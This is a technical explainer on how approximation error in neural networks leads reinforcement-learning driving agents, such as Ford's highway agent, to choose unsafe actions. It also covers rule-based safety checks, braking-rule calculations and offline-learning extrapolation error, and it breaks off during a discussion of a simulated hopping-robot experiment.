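# Function approximation as a source of unsafe actions in reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles

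## How a learned driver chooses actions, and where approximation error enters

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to make a series of decisions by trying actions and collecting numerical rewards. Carmakers and universities have used it to train driving agents, which decide when an autonomous vehicle should brake, speed up or change lane. Such an agent usually stores what it has learned in a neural network, a function with many adjustable numbers (weights) that turns a description of the traffic into a score for each possible action. Using a fitted function in place of an exact record is called *function approximation*. Training covers only some of the situations that a road can produce, but the network still outputs scores for all the others. If the score of a dangerous action comes out too high, the agent takes that action.

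One example of a learned driver is the Ford agent described in *Autonomous Highway Driving using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nageshrao, Tseng and Filev, 2019). It drives one car, the *ego vehicle*, on a simulated three-lane highway. Its input at each step, the *state*, is a list of 27 numbers. Twenty-four give the distances and relative speeds of up to six nearby vehicles, and the other three give the ego vehicle's forward speed, sideways speed and position across the road. Each of the twelve possible *actions* combines one of four speed choices (maintain, accelerate, brake, brake hard) with one of three lane choices (stay, left, right). After each action, the simulator updates the traffic and returns a *reward*, a number that scores the step by the designers' criteria. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each state.

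Suppose, with rewards invented for illustration, that each step of ordinary driving gives a reward of 1, while a collision gives −100 and ends the drive. The agent multiplies future rewards by a discount factor γ, here 0.9, for every step of delay. The ego vehicle is behind a slow lorry. If it stays in its lane and all goes well from then on, its discounted rewards are 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. It could also move left into a tight gap. That usually works and also yields 10, but one time in 22 it ends in a crash, so the average is (21 × 10 − 100) / 22 = 5. These averages are *Q-values*, the expected sums of discounted future rewards after taking a given action in a given state. An agent with exact Q-values stays behind the lorry, but the two Q-values differ by only 5 because averaging turns a serious risk of a crash into a fairly modest difference in score.

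Q-values satisfy a consistency condition, the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) = E[ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the state that follows. The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′, and E is the average over the ways traffic may develop. An action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. Staying in lane satisfies the equation, since 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.

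### Why a table will not do

With a table, the agent could keep one entry for each pair of state and action. After every step it would move that entry part of the way towards the right-hand side of the Bellman equation:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) )

where η is the step size. This is tabular Q-learning, and it comes with a guarantee. As Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, explains, the entries converge to the correct Q-values if the agent visits every pair infinitely often and the step size shrinks suitably. The update changes one entry and leaves all the others alone. An entry that the agent has never visited still holds whatever number it started with, so the table contains no information about that situation, and a simple count of visits would reveal as much.

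A table with an entry for every combination of state and action would be too large for driving. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) counts 320 million entries for a robot with six state variables, each cut into 20 steps, and five actions. The Ford agent has 27 variables and twelve actions. Cutting each variable into just two halves (near or far, fast or slow) already gives about 1.6 billion entries, and such a table might not distinguish a car 5 metres ahead from one 40 metres ahead. Ten steps per variable give more than 10²⁸ entries. No agent could visit more than a small fraction of these, so on a real road it would nearly always be in a situation whose entry was blank. A driving agent has to apply experience from one situation to similar ones, which a table cannot do, so even a cautious engineer cannot avoid approximation.

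Deep Q-learning puts a network in the table's place. The network takes in the state and outputs one Q-value for each action, and training adjusts its weights w to reduce the loss

L(w) = ( r + γ · max Q(s′, a′; w⁻) − Q(s, a; w) )²

averaged over batches of stored experience. The first two terms inside the bracket form the target, a sample of the Bellman equation's right-hand side. The symbol w⁻ stands for an older copy of the weights, the *target network*, which keeps the target from moving with every update. After training, the agent runs the network and takes the action with the highest output. Since all states share the same weights, an update for one state changes the outputs for many others. That is how the network generalises, and it is also how it goes wrong. A network has no blank entries. For a state unlike anything in training it outputs twelve ordinary-looking numbers, and nothing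 in those numbers marks them as guesses.

*Actor-critic* methods instead train a policy network, the actor, which outputs probabilities for the actions, or a steering angle and an acceleration directly. A second network, the critic, estimates values, and training shifts the actor towards actions that turned out better than the critic's estimate for that state. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a widely used actor-critic method. Plaat (2026) explains in *Learning to Play* that, unlike deep Q-learning, PPO learns from experience gathered with the latest version of its policy rather than from old stored experience, and keeps each new policy close to the last one. The actor does not have to search for the highest Q-value while driving, which removes one source of error. But the critic's errors affect the actor during training, and the actor is itself a fitted function that outputs an action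 in every state, including unfamiliar ones.

Nageshrao and colleagues give the example of a highway with one lane closed off by concrete blocks. Even after training has converged and exploration is switched off, the agent still has a small probability of steering into the blocks. They attribute this risk to function approximation. The risk can arise in four ways, which often act together.

### Poor fit to rare events

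Training minimises an average error, so errors in rare situations have little effect on it. Suppose that one stored transition in 100,000 shows a vehicle stopped across the lane, and that the network's Q-value for "maintain speed" in that state is wrong by 100 points. This raises the average squared error by 0.1, as much as an error of about 0.3 points in all the other states would. The training curve can therefore look flat while the network is badly wrong about the case that matters most. Bista's definition of the objective makes this dependence explicit by weighting the squared value error in each state by how often that state occurs.

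The shape of the functions a network can represent also contributes to the error. Many networks are built from *rectified linear units* (ReLUs), which output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise, so the network's output is made of flat pieces joined at kinks. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) estimate the resulting error in *Exactness at Inference*. Between two neighbouring kinks a distance h apart, a straight line misses a curve by up to about h²/8 times the curve's second derivative, so doubling the spacing quadruples the error. They also fitted the curve x² with small networks of fixed size, using 5, 10, 25 and 150 points. Going from 5 to 150 points cut the error from 0.399 to 0.052, although the number of kinks in use rose only from 10 to 12. The extra data mostly improved the placement of existing kinks. Where data are sparse, the flat pieces stay large. This is a problem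 for a driving agent because the value of a lane change drops steeply just where the gap becomes too small, and near-misses are scarce in the data.

An engineer can replay rare or surprising transitions more often than they occur. This improves the fit but has a drawback, discussed below under the deadly triad.

### Extrapolation outside the data

A situation can also lie outside the training data altogether. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* that the output of a ReLU network approaches a straight line along any straight path away from the origin. The proof covers two-layer networks of unlimited width under an idealised form of training, but their experiments with ordinary networks showed the same pattern. It set in almost immediately beyond the training data, where straight lines fitted the networks' outputs with a coefficient of determination above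 0.99.

So the network continues whatever trend it has at the edge of its data. If an agent has only met closing speeds up to 15 metres per second, and going a little faster within that range has mostly meant a little more reward, the network may extend the rising line to 30 metres per second, although the true value has dropped sharply by then. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) describes the same effect for actions, where an estimated value that rises towards the edge of the recorded actions keeps rising beyond them, so that unseen actions look best.

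A ReLU network's linear extrapolation can also slope downwards, and it is sometimes correct. Xu and colleagues showed that the network recovers a linear function everywhere if the training data extend in all directions, but fails if one input never varied in training or only took values of one sign. The data must cover combinations of inputs as well as the range of each input. Their example is a collection of pictures in which camels appear only in deserts. A driving agent may likewise have training data on pedestrians in town streets and on high speeds on motorways, but none on pedestrians on motorways.

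Other kinds of network have this problem too, though the details differ. Rocha and colleagues note that the theorem covers only ReLUs, but report that networks using a smoother unit, the GELU, also diverged from the target on both sides of the data. *Layer normalisation*, which rescales the signals inside the network, limits how large the outputs can get, but does not ensure that actions are ranked correctly. In a small regression test in *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling in Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*, it removed the most extreme overestimates, but the values outside the data were still too high relative to those inside.

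An agent that is still learning by interaction can partly correct its overestimates by trying the overrated actions and getting bad rewards. An agent that learns from a fixed set of recordings can't do this, nor can one whose weights engineers have frozen for use on the road.

### Overestimation from taking the maximum

Errors can do harm even when each estimate is unbiased. Picking the highest of several noisy estimates favours those with large positive errors, so the chosen estimate is too high on average. In symbols, E[max X] ≥ max E[X].

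If twelve actions are equally good and each estimate carries an independent error drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), the highest estimate is about 1.63 too high on average. If the errors are instead spread evenly between −1 and 1, the average overestimate is 11/13, or about 0.85, according to a formula in van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015). Their paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, also proves that the bias arises whatever the source of the errors, including chance in the environment and function approximation. The bias grows slowly with the number of actions. For normal errors, the upper bound in *QSIM* (2026) grows with the square root of the logarithm of that number.

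The training target in deep Q-learning includes a maximum over estimated Q-values, so the overestimation bias passes from each state to the states before it. The bias can change which action the car chooses because it raises some Q-values more than others; an equal increase would leave the ranking of actions unchanged. Murphy gives an example in which one action ends the episode with reward 0, and another leads to a state with many options whose rewards average −0.1 but vary widely. An agent may prefer the second action for a while, even though it is worse, because at least one of the many noisy options is likely to look good. On the road, the corresponding mistake would be to overrate a manoeuvre that leads into dense, unpredictable traffic.

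The usual remedy is *double Q-learning*, in which one network picks the best next action and another scores it. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver built it into deep Q-learning after finding substantial overestimation in some Atari video games. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the standard version as only partly fixing the problem. Double Q-learning also changes only the training target. When the trained agent drives, it still takes the action with the highest estimate, even if an error made that estimate the highest.

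In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) express the chance that a worse action gets the higher estimate as the probability that the difference between the two errors exceeds the true gap in value. In the lorry example, suppose staying in lane is worth 10, and the network has seen it so often that its estimate is exact. The tight lane change is worth 5, and its estimate has a normally distributed error with mean zero.

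| Standard deviation of the error | How often the unsafe action wins |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 31% |

The lane change is equally dangerous in both rows, but the network's estimate of its value is less accurate in the second. Estimates are least accurate for rarely tried actions. The chance of choosing a bad action also rises with the number of bad actions available. With eleven such actions instead of one, and independent errors of standard deviation 2, at least one has a higher estimated value than the safe action in 6.6% of cases.

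These percentages describe variation across many different situations, not the chance of a mistake each time a car meets the same situation. A frozen network that makes the same calculation in the same state makes the same mistake every time, and so does every copy of it in other cars.

### The deadly triad

The fourth route is the training process. *Bootstrapping* means updating one estimate from another, as with the Bellman target. *Off-policy* learning means learning about one policy from the behaviour of another, for instance from stored experience generated by earlier versions of the agent's policy. Combining both with function approximation can make the estimates diverge, and Sutton and Barto named this combination the *deadly triad*.

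*Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) shows how value estimates can diverge, using a minimal example from Tsitsiklis and Van Roy with two states and one weight, w. The estimated value of the first state is w and that of the second is 2w. The first state leads to the second, and all rewards are zero, so the correct weight is w = 0. If only the first state is updated, its target is γ · 2w and its current value is w, so the update is proportional to (2γ − 1)w. For any γ above one half, this moves a nonzero w further from zero, in steps that grow as w does. This happens because the two estimates share a weight, so raising the first state's estimate also raises its target. A table would store the two values separately, so updating the first would not change its target and this divergence could not occur.

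In 2018 it was unclear how often deep Q-networks diverge in practice. They combine function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning, yet had learned to play Atari games. Van Hasselt and colleagues trained variants with 336 different settings on 57 games, three times each. No run diverged without limit, but many showed "soft divergence", meaning that their estimates exceeded 100, the highest true Q-value the games' rewards allowed. Soft divergence occurred in 61% of plain Q-learning runs, and in 94% of those that bootstrapped after a single step. With double Q-learning and a target network, the rate was around 10%. Estimates often exceeded a million and then returned to plausible values.

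Runs with unrealistic values tended to play worse, although some played well, presumably because the actions were still ranked correctly. Replaying surprising transitions more often, the remedy for poor fit to rare events, raised the rate of soft divergence from 52% to 77% for plain Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning. Training more often on near-misses may therefore make the network's values less stable.

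These experiments are old and used video games, with training runs too short for top performance. Recent textbooks treat the triad as a known hazard with workable countermeasures. Murphy lists target networks among them and cites a 2024 proof that learning converges even off-policy if the network's last hidden layer is wide enough, its final-layer weights stay bounded and layer normalisation limits the size of its internal signals. Bista says the triad explains why naive versions of deep reinforcement learning fail, but is no argument against the method itself. Plaat, in a text with a preface from 2020, is more guarded and writes that the fundamental reasons for instability still exist. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) still describes the behaviour of Q-learning with function approximation as not fully understood, and notes that it can be unstable even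 when the function is linear.

Chen and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which a reward for one action raises the network's estimate for the same action in the next, similar-looking state. The maximum in the training target then selects that action, which raises the target again. In the idealised case the estimate stops rising at r / (1 − γ), so it is inflated but finite, which is consistent with the 2018 findings. For a driving agent, the more likely danger is a training run that converges with some actions ranked in the wrong order, since engineers would notice one that diverged.

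### Other causes of unsafe actions

A learned driver can act dangerously for reasons unrelated to approximation, which need different remedies. A useful way to check whether approximation is the cause is to ask what an agent with perfect Q-values would have done, given the same reward and input.

During training, agents often take random actions because they cannot learn about actions they never try. A crash caused by such an *exploration* step is not the network's error, since the network may have ranked that action last. Turning exploration off prevents these crashes but does not change the approximation error.

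If the designers set the penalty for a collision too low, even a perfect agent would take the tight gap. With a penalty of 1 instead of 100 in the lorry example, the lane change is worth 9.5, and saving a little time could easily make it the preferred action. Better approximation would then make the agent choose the dangerous action more reliably.

Hidden road users and sensor errors make the agent's input incomplete or wrong. A child behind a parked van does not appear in the state, and a faulty radar may report a gap where there is a car. An agent with exact Q-values for the state it received could still hit the child or the car. Input errors and approximation errors can also occur together, because a sensor fault may produce a combination of numbers that never occurred in training, and the network then extrapolates from a false input.

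### Two kinds of uncertainty

*Aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance in the traffic. For example, the driver in the next lane may or may not brake, and more data won't settle which. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. In the lorry example, the one-in-22 chance of a crash is aleatoric. A correct Q-value already includes it, which is why the lane change is worth 5 and not 10. The error in the network's estimate of that 5 is epistemic. More experience of tight gaps would not make the gap less dangerous, but it might reduce the standard deviation of the error from 10 to 2, which would make the unsafe choice rare instead of common.

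A Q-value is a single number that captures neither aleatoric nor epistemic uncertainty. An agent can capture aleatoric uncertainty by learning the whole distribution of possible returns instead of their average. But in a situation not covered by its training, a network can be just as wrong about the distribution as about the average, so epistemic uncertainty needs a separate measure, such as the disagreement within an *ensemble* of separately trained networks.

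## Ford's highway driver and its rule-based safety check

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016) argued in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* that raising the penalty for a crash until no dangerous action could seem worthwhile fails to make a learned driver safer. All three worked at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems.

In their example, an agent learns to overtake. An ordinary drive earns a total reward, or *return*, between −1 and 1, depending on how smoothly the car gets past. A drive that ends in an accident earns −r. If accidents have probability p, they lower the average return by p × r. When p × r is far below 1, the agent can gain more from extra overtaking than it loses from extra crashes, so training may favour a reckless policy. The designers therefore need a penalty well above 1/p to keep the accident probability down to p.

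Such a penalty makes the return wildly variable. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that

Var(R) ≥ p·r² − (p·r + 1 − p)²

which is roughly p·r² once r is at least 1/p. Take p = 10⁻⁹, the target they suggest, and r = 10¹⁰, ten times 1/p. Accidents then lower the average return by 10, enough to outweigh anything the agent could gain by overtaking. But the variance is about 10⁻⁹ × 10²⁰ = 10¹¹, which means a standard deviation of some 316,000 for a number that lies between −1 and 1 in all but one drive in a billion. Measuring the average return to within about 1 would take 10¹¹ drives. Even the first accident comes only after a billion drives on average. At 25 seconds each, the length of a drive in their own experiment, that is nearly 800 years on the road.

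Training requires an estimate of how the average return changes when the network's weights change, and this estimate has to come from the same noisy returns as the average itself. A common way to reduce this noise is to subtract a typical return, the *baseline*, from each result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this would only move the noise elsewhere, because the agent would have to estimate the baseline from the same data.

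Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, reached a similar result in a different way. They suppose that only a small fraction of the training data carries useful information about safety, namely the critical events (crashes and near-misses). If that fraction is one in a million, then under an independence assumption, training on all the data gives an estimate with at least a million times the variance of one that uses only the critical events. Their conclusion is more hopeful, since it suggests training on those events. They add that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also has to learn from cases where the car narrowly avoided one.

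The main limit of the 2016 argument is that it applies to an agent that meets accidents as rarely as they really happen, and a simulator can stage them far more often. In *Driving The Long Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, two of the three Mobileye researchers who made that argument, propose giving rare situations more weight in training. Their method would search automatically for ones that a system reliably gets wrong, such as a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, then collect or generate many variations of each and train on the worst. The post promotes Mobileye's own tool, but its premise, that rare failures carry little weight in an average training error, does not depend on the tool. A companion post, *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), calculates that for a simplified classifier, the number of training steps needed to learn a rare case grows with 1/p²,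 where p is the case's frequency, so a case half as common takes four times as many steps.

A bigger penalty would also not remove the approximation error. It would change the Q-values in situations where the agent has crashed or come close, but the network would still extrapolate in unfamiliar traffic. The bigger penalty may even make the fit worse, because the network would have to represent a much steeper drop in Q-value between a gap that is just large enough and one that is just too small.

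### Learned desires and a fixed planner

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concluded that hard safety limits belong outside the learned part of the policy. They split the policy into a network that maps the state to a set of "Desires" and a conventional, non-learned planner that turns the Desires into a path.

They demonstrated the split on a double merge, where cars arrive from the left and the right and many want to cross to the other side. The Desires consist of a target speed, a target position across the road (the centre of a lane or the line between two) and a label for every other vehicle (give way to it, take way from it, or keep an offset from it). Each Desire becomes a cost. If the label is "give way", for example, the ego vehicle should reach the point where the two paths cross at least half a second after the other car, and the cost is the number of seconds by which it falls short.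 The planner looks for the path with the lowest total cost, subject to constraints that no cost can override. The path may not leave the road or come close to the predicted position of another vehicle at nearly the same moment.

An approximation error in the network can therefore distort the costs, but the constraints still apply. If the network wrongly labels a fast-approaching car "take way", cutting in front of it gets a low cost, but the planner still rejects every path that passes too close to the car's predicted position.

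The protection depends on the accuracy of those predictions, and in the experiment it extended only one second ahead, because each path had ten points 0.1 seconds apart. A car at 16 metres per second, the speed in the paper's example, needs four seconds to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². A series of paths that are each safe for one second could therefore lead the car into a position with no safe path left, unless further constraints prevent this.

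Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first trained the network to imitate human drivers and then improved it in simulation against copies of itself. They used proprietary software, called the result a demonstration rather than a reproducible experiment, and gave no collision rate. At that point, they had supported the split with an argument but not with data.

### How the Ford agent learns

The Ford study provides some data on a simpler version of the same idea. A network chooses a manoeuvre, and conventional controllers carry it out. Before they do, a few hand-written rules, which Nageshrao and colleagues call a *short-horizon safety check*, can replace the manoeuvre with another. The check is an early example of a *safety layer*. It runs during training and stays on afterwards to catch the errors that function approximation leaves in the converged network.

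The agent has 27 inputs, 24 of which describe the nearest vehicles ahead and behind in each lane, giving their distance and relative speed both along and across the road. Its twelve actions include accelerating at 2 m/s², braking at 2 m/s² and braking hard at 4 m/s². A lane change takes five seconds, and the system can abort it at any step.

The network is a double deep Q-network with two 100-unit hidden layers. It makes one decision per second with a discount factor of 0.9, so a reward ten seconds away counts for about a third of an immediate one. The driving reward has three parts, for speed, lane position and distance to the car ahead. Each part is zero at best and negative otherwise. In the example Nageshrao and colleagues plot, the ideal is 30 metres per second in the centre lane with at least 40 metres of clear road ahead.

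The agent trained on a simulated three-lane ring, which stands in for an endless straight highway. Each episode began with up to 30 cars placed at random within 250 metres of the ego vehicle. The other cars had random top speeds and sometimes changed lane at random, but they always took account of the car ahead and never ran into it. The ego vehicle could therefore brake late or suddenly without being hit by a car behind it in the same lane, which makes the simulation safer than real traffic. Training lasted 10,000 episodes of at most 200 seconds each, or at most about 23 days of driving.

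In the example of the lane closed by concrete blocks, an agent that explores at random may have to hit the blocks several times before its Q-value for steering right falls. The check prevents these crashes, and any that the trained network's errors might later cause, by forbidding any change to the right from the rightmost lane. However, none of the 27 inputs describes a concrete block, so another part of the car has to work out which lanes are open.

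The check also changes what the network learns. When it rejects an action, the car carries out the replacement, and the program stores the state, the rejected action and the reward for a collision in a "collision buffer". Real collisions go into the same buffer, and all other transitions go into a "safe buffer". Training draws on both, so the network gets plenty of examples of actions labelled as disastrous, even though real accidents are rare. The targets for these examples are also more stable than usual, because each is just the collision reward, with no bootstrapping.

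But the network also learns the gaps in the rules. If the rules permit a dangerous action, the transition goes into the safe buffer unless the car crashes at that step. Nageshrao and colleagues found that the two buffers worked marginally better than prioritised replay, which repeats surprising transitions more often.

Without the safety check, training always ended in collision and never produced a decent policy. With it, the agent converged after nearly 2,000 episodes and reached an average reward of about −0.025 per decision, close to the maximum of zero. The agent also drove faster on average than two conventional controllers, except in dense traffic, where changing lanes was neither safe nor useful and all three drove at about the same speed.

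We can learn little about approximation error by itself from the check's effect during training, because the agent took at least a fifth of its actions at random throughout. The results after training are more informative.

### Interventions that never reached zero

Nageshrao and colleagues switched exploration off and counted how often the safety check intervened over 30,000 further episodes. With the network frozen, the average number of interventions stayed constant. In a second version, they added every rejected action to the collision buffer and continued training at a lower learning rate. Interventions then fell steadily but never reached zero.

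Nageshrao and colleagues suggest that function approximation or the rigid, static safety rules may explain the interventions. Rigid rules can flag an action that was safe in the circumstances, so some interventions may have been false alarms.

The number of interventions cannot be used to distinguish between these explanations, and the wording of the rules suggests a third. Within a lane, the check applies whenever the gap is too small and the ego vehicle is faster than the car ahead, whatever action the network proposes. If another car cuts in closely, the check would intervene even if the network had already chosen to brake. Because the simulated cars change lanes at random, even an agent with perfect Q-values would sometimes trigger it. The steady fall in interventions is good evidence that retraining removed some of the network's errors, but the number that remained does not measure how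 many errors were left. It is also not a crash rate, because an intervention may prevent a crash, come too late or be unnecessary.

### Whether the braking rule would stop the car

The check accepts a situation if

d − 3·v > 15

where d is the distance to the other vehicle in metres and v is the speed at which the two are closing, in metres per second. In other words, the gap must exceed 15 metres plus three seconds of closing. For a lane change, the check applies this test to the car ahead and to the cars in front and behind in the target lane, and it keeps doing so until the manoeuvre is over.

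If the test fails within the lane, the replacement depends on the *time to collision*, which is d divided by v:

- above 3 seconds, maintain speed
- from 3 down to 2 seconds, brake at 2 m/s²
- at 2 seconds or less, brake hard at 4 m/s²

The following calculation uses Nageshrao and colleagues' constants for a case they do not work through, in which a car drives at 25 metres per second (90 km/h) towards a stationary car. It assumes that the agent has not already braked or changed lane. A well-trained agent normally would have, but the check is there for when the network chooses the wrong action.

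Hard braking begins at 2 seconds, when the cars are 50 metres apart. Stopping from 25 metres per second at 4 m/s² takes 25² / (2 × 4), or about 78 metres. The gentler braking beforehand helps a little, but not enough. In the study's own equations of motion, with one decision per second, the approach looks like this:

| Time | Gap | Speed | Time to collision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 100 m | 25 m/s | 4.0 s | maintain (agent's choice) |
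| 1 s | 75 m | 25 m/s | 3.0 s | brake |
| 2 s | 50 m | 23 m/s | 2.2 s | brake |
| 3 s | 27 m | 21 m/s | 1.3 s | brake hard |
| 4 s | 6 m | 17 m/s | 0.4 s | brake hard |

The car hits the stationary one within the next second, at 17 metres per second. The coarse time step accounts for part of that speed. If the brakes could respond at any instant, the impact speed would be about 12 metres per second, which is still a serious crash.

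The gap test is better than the braking rule. The car first fails the test at a gap of 90 metres, where hard braking would stop it with 12 metres to spare. But for the next 15 metres the check replaces the agent's action with "maintain speed", and by 75 metres even hard braking is too late. The study's text also describes the 3-second threshold as the point above which the agent's own decision counts as safe, so the check might not override an early decision to brake. Checking once per second also reduces the margin, because the car travels 25 metres between checks.

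The problem is that the rule sets its thresholds in seconds. When the speed doubles, the distance covered in two seconds also doubles, but the braking distance quadruples. If hard braking at 4 m/s² starts two seconds before a collision, it prevents the collision only at closing speeds up to 16 metres per second. The rule would usually work in flowing highway traffic, where cars mostly move at similar speeds, but it would fail at the tail end of a traffic jam. A real car on dry asphalt can brake about twice as hard and would stop within the 50 metres. The calculation therefore shows only that these rules and constants don't guarantee safety, not that a Ford would crash.

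Nageshrao and colleagues describe their rules as similar to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, a set of formal driving rules from Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. The two differ in exactly the respect that matters here. The 2017 rules require the rear car to keep a distance of at least

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² / (2·b) − v_f² / (2·B)

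or zero if the result is negative. The rear car drives at v_r and the front car at v_f. The formula assumes the worst: the front car brakes as hard as it can, at B, while the rear car accelerates at a for a response time ρ and only then brakes, at b. With Ford's accelerations and a response time of one second, the required distance to a stationary car is about 117 metres, compared with 90 under Ford's test. The contrast is sharper when both cars drive at 25 metres per second. The closing speed is then zero, so Ford's test is satisfied with any gap over 15 metres. The 2017 formula gives 39 metres even if the front car can brake no harder than the rear one.

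The paper proves that a rear car that responds to this distance as the 2017 rules prescribe will never hit the car in front, provided the front car doesn't brake harder than B or drive backwards. Choosing B is difficult. A low value lets cars follow closely but leaves more cases in which the assumption is false. A very high value would make normal traffic impossible, because each car would have to treat the one ahead as if it were about to stop dead. The paper proposes that regulators set such values.

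### Collisions behind hand-written rules

*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Enhanced Safety for Autonomous Highway Driving* (Baheri, Nageshrao and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by the Ford researchers, describes a slightly smaller agent, with 20 inputs and 8 actions, trained using the same gap rule. In 3,000 test runs after training, the agent with only the hand-written rule still had collisions, and had more in denser traffic. The researchers attributed this to the variety in how other drivers behave, which fixed rules about distance and speed do not capture, and said that even one collision is too many in this field.

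Baheri and colleagues addressed this by adding a second network that predicts the traffic several steps ahead. If a predicted state breaks the gap rule, the agent receives a penalty during training. This significantly reduced collisions but did not eliminate them. The predictor is itself a fitted function, so it has the same difficulty as the original agent. It was trained on drives by an earlier version of the agent, so its forecasts are least reliable in the kinds of traffic that version rarely met.

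*Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards* (Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues, 2026) gives a better idea of what careful hand-written rules can achieve. It tests a guard made of five rules, placed around a strong learned driver without changing the driver's weights. The rules cover obstacles on the planned path, the speed limit, red lights, pedestrians and steering at speed. If a command breaks a rule, the guard substitutes the nearest command that satisfies all five. The obstacle rule uses full braking distances, so it avoids the flaw in Ford's thresholds. The driver learned by imitating an expert rather than by reinforcement, but a guard like this acts only on commands, so it could also correct those of a Q-network.

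They used 100 pairs of short simulated routes. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard, once with familiar objects and once with unfamiliar ones, which makes this a fairly direct test of errors outside the training distribution. On the unfamiliar routes the guard had these effects:

| Share of unfamiliar routes | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Completed cleanly | 70.7% | 81.3% |
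| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% | 3.0% |
| Collision with a fixed object | 15.0% | 7.7% |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% | 3.3% |
| Driving too slowly | 72.3% | 92.0% |

The rules prevented about half of the collisions with pedestrians and fixed objects and under a third of those with vehicles, but they also caused delays. On familiar routes, where the driver was already good, the rules made the results slightly worse.

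Patiño Idarraga and colleagues identify two reasons why collisions and failures remain. The guard can only respond to what the sensors and perception software detect, and most of that information comes from the same network whose commands it is checking. Radar helps because it detects solid objects that the network doesn't recognise. The guard also can't make a better plan. In one case the driver steered into the oncoming lane, no permitted command was left, and the guard stopped the car there. The benchmark scores that as a timeout, but on a real road the car would still be in danger.

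Ford's replacement rule has the same weakness, because it can only slow the car or hold its speed. One way around this is to generate several proposals with the learned planner and discard the unsafe ones. PlusAI (2026), a developer of self-driving trucks, describes a system in which a "Guardrails" layer checks the candidate paths for collisions before the truck follows one. Another way is to use the safety rule earlier, to choose which learned component controls the car. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026) use a safe-distance rule to select among up to 11 deep Q-networks, partly because sudden switches between a learned policy and a conventional controller can make the car jerk or become unstable. They report better safety and efficiency than earlier methods in simulated two-lane traffic.

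Waymo's driverless cars also use a form of safety check on public roads. According to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard system compares every path the cars propose with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a hard backstop if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo describes this system as AI-based and says it incorporates reinforcement learning. Even if the limits are fixed, approximation error can also enter the check if fitted functions help judge whether a path respects them.

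## Learning from recorded data: high values for actions nobody took

A rule-based check corrects a dangerous action after the network has ranked it best. Researchers in *offline reinforcement learning* have tried to prevent that ranking. Their agents learn from a fixed set of recordings and never act during training.

Developers of autonomous vehicles want agents that learn from recorded data because they have huge archives of recorded driving, and learning by trial and error on real roads would be dangerous. The simplest way to use the recordings is *behavioural cloning*, which trains a network to copy what the recorded driver did in each state. As *From Imitation to Optimization* (Guillen-Perez, 2025) explains, the copy is never exact, so the car drifts into states slightly different from the recorded ones, where the network copies less well, and the errors build up. An agent that learns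 Q-values from the same recordings could in principle recover from a mistake, and even drive better than the people it learned from.

An agent that learns only from recorded data cannot correct an overrated action by trying it, getting a poor reward and lowering its Q-value. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) point out in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* that when an agent can try actions, an overestimate can even be useful, because it leads the agent to collect data where its value estimates are most uncertain. In offline learning the error stays, and the maximum in the training target passes it on to the recorded actions that lead to states where the overrated action is available. Because the agent learns from someone else's behaviour, all three elements of the deadly triad are also present.

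### A hopping robot that never got to hop

Fujimoto and colleagues named this problem *extrapolation error* and showed how severe it can be. Their experiment used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for hopping forward. The learning method was DDPG, an actor-critic method that trains the actor to output the action the critic scores highest. In each test, one agent generated data by controlling the robot, and an offline agent learned from those data without ever controlling it.

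- **Final buffer.** The data were the complete training history of a DDPG agent, a million steps long. The agent added a lot of random noise to its actions so that the data would cover many situations. The offline agent still performed worse than the agent that had produced the data, and its value estimates were highly unstable.
- **Concurrent.** Two agents learned side by side, with the same method and from the same data, but only one of them controlled the robot. That agent's value estimates stayed stable. The other agent performed much worse in every single trial, and its estimates diverged.
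- **Imitation.** A fully trained expert produced a million steps of data. The offline agent soon began to choose actions that the expert had not taken. Its value estimates diverged rapidly and it failed to learn the task.

The concurrent test is the most striking, because the two agents differed only in their starting weights and in which of them acted. The acting agent tried the actions it overrated and corrected its estimates, while the passive agent overrated other actions that neither agent tried.

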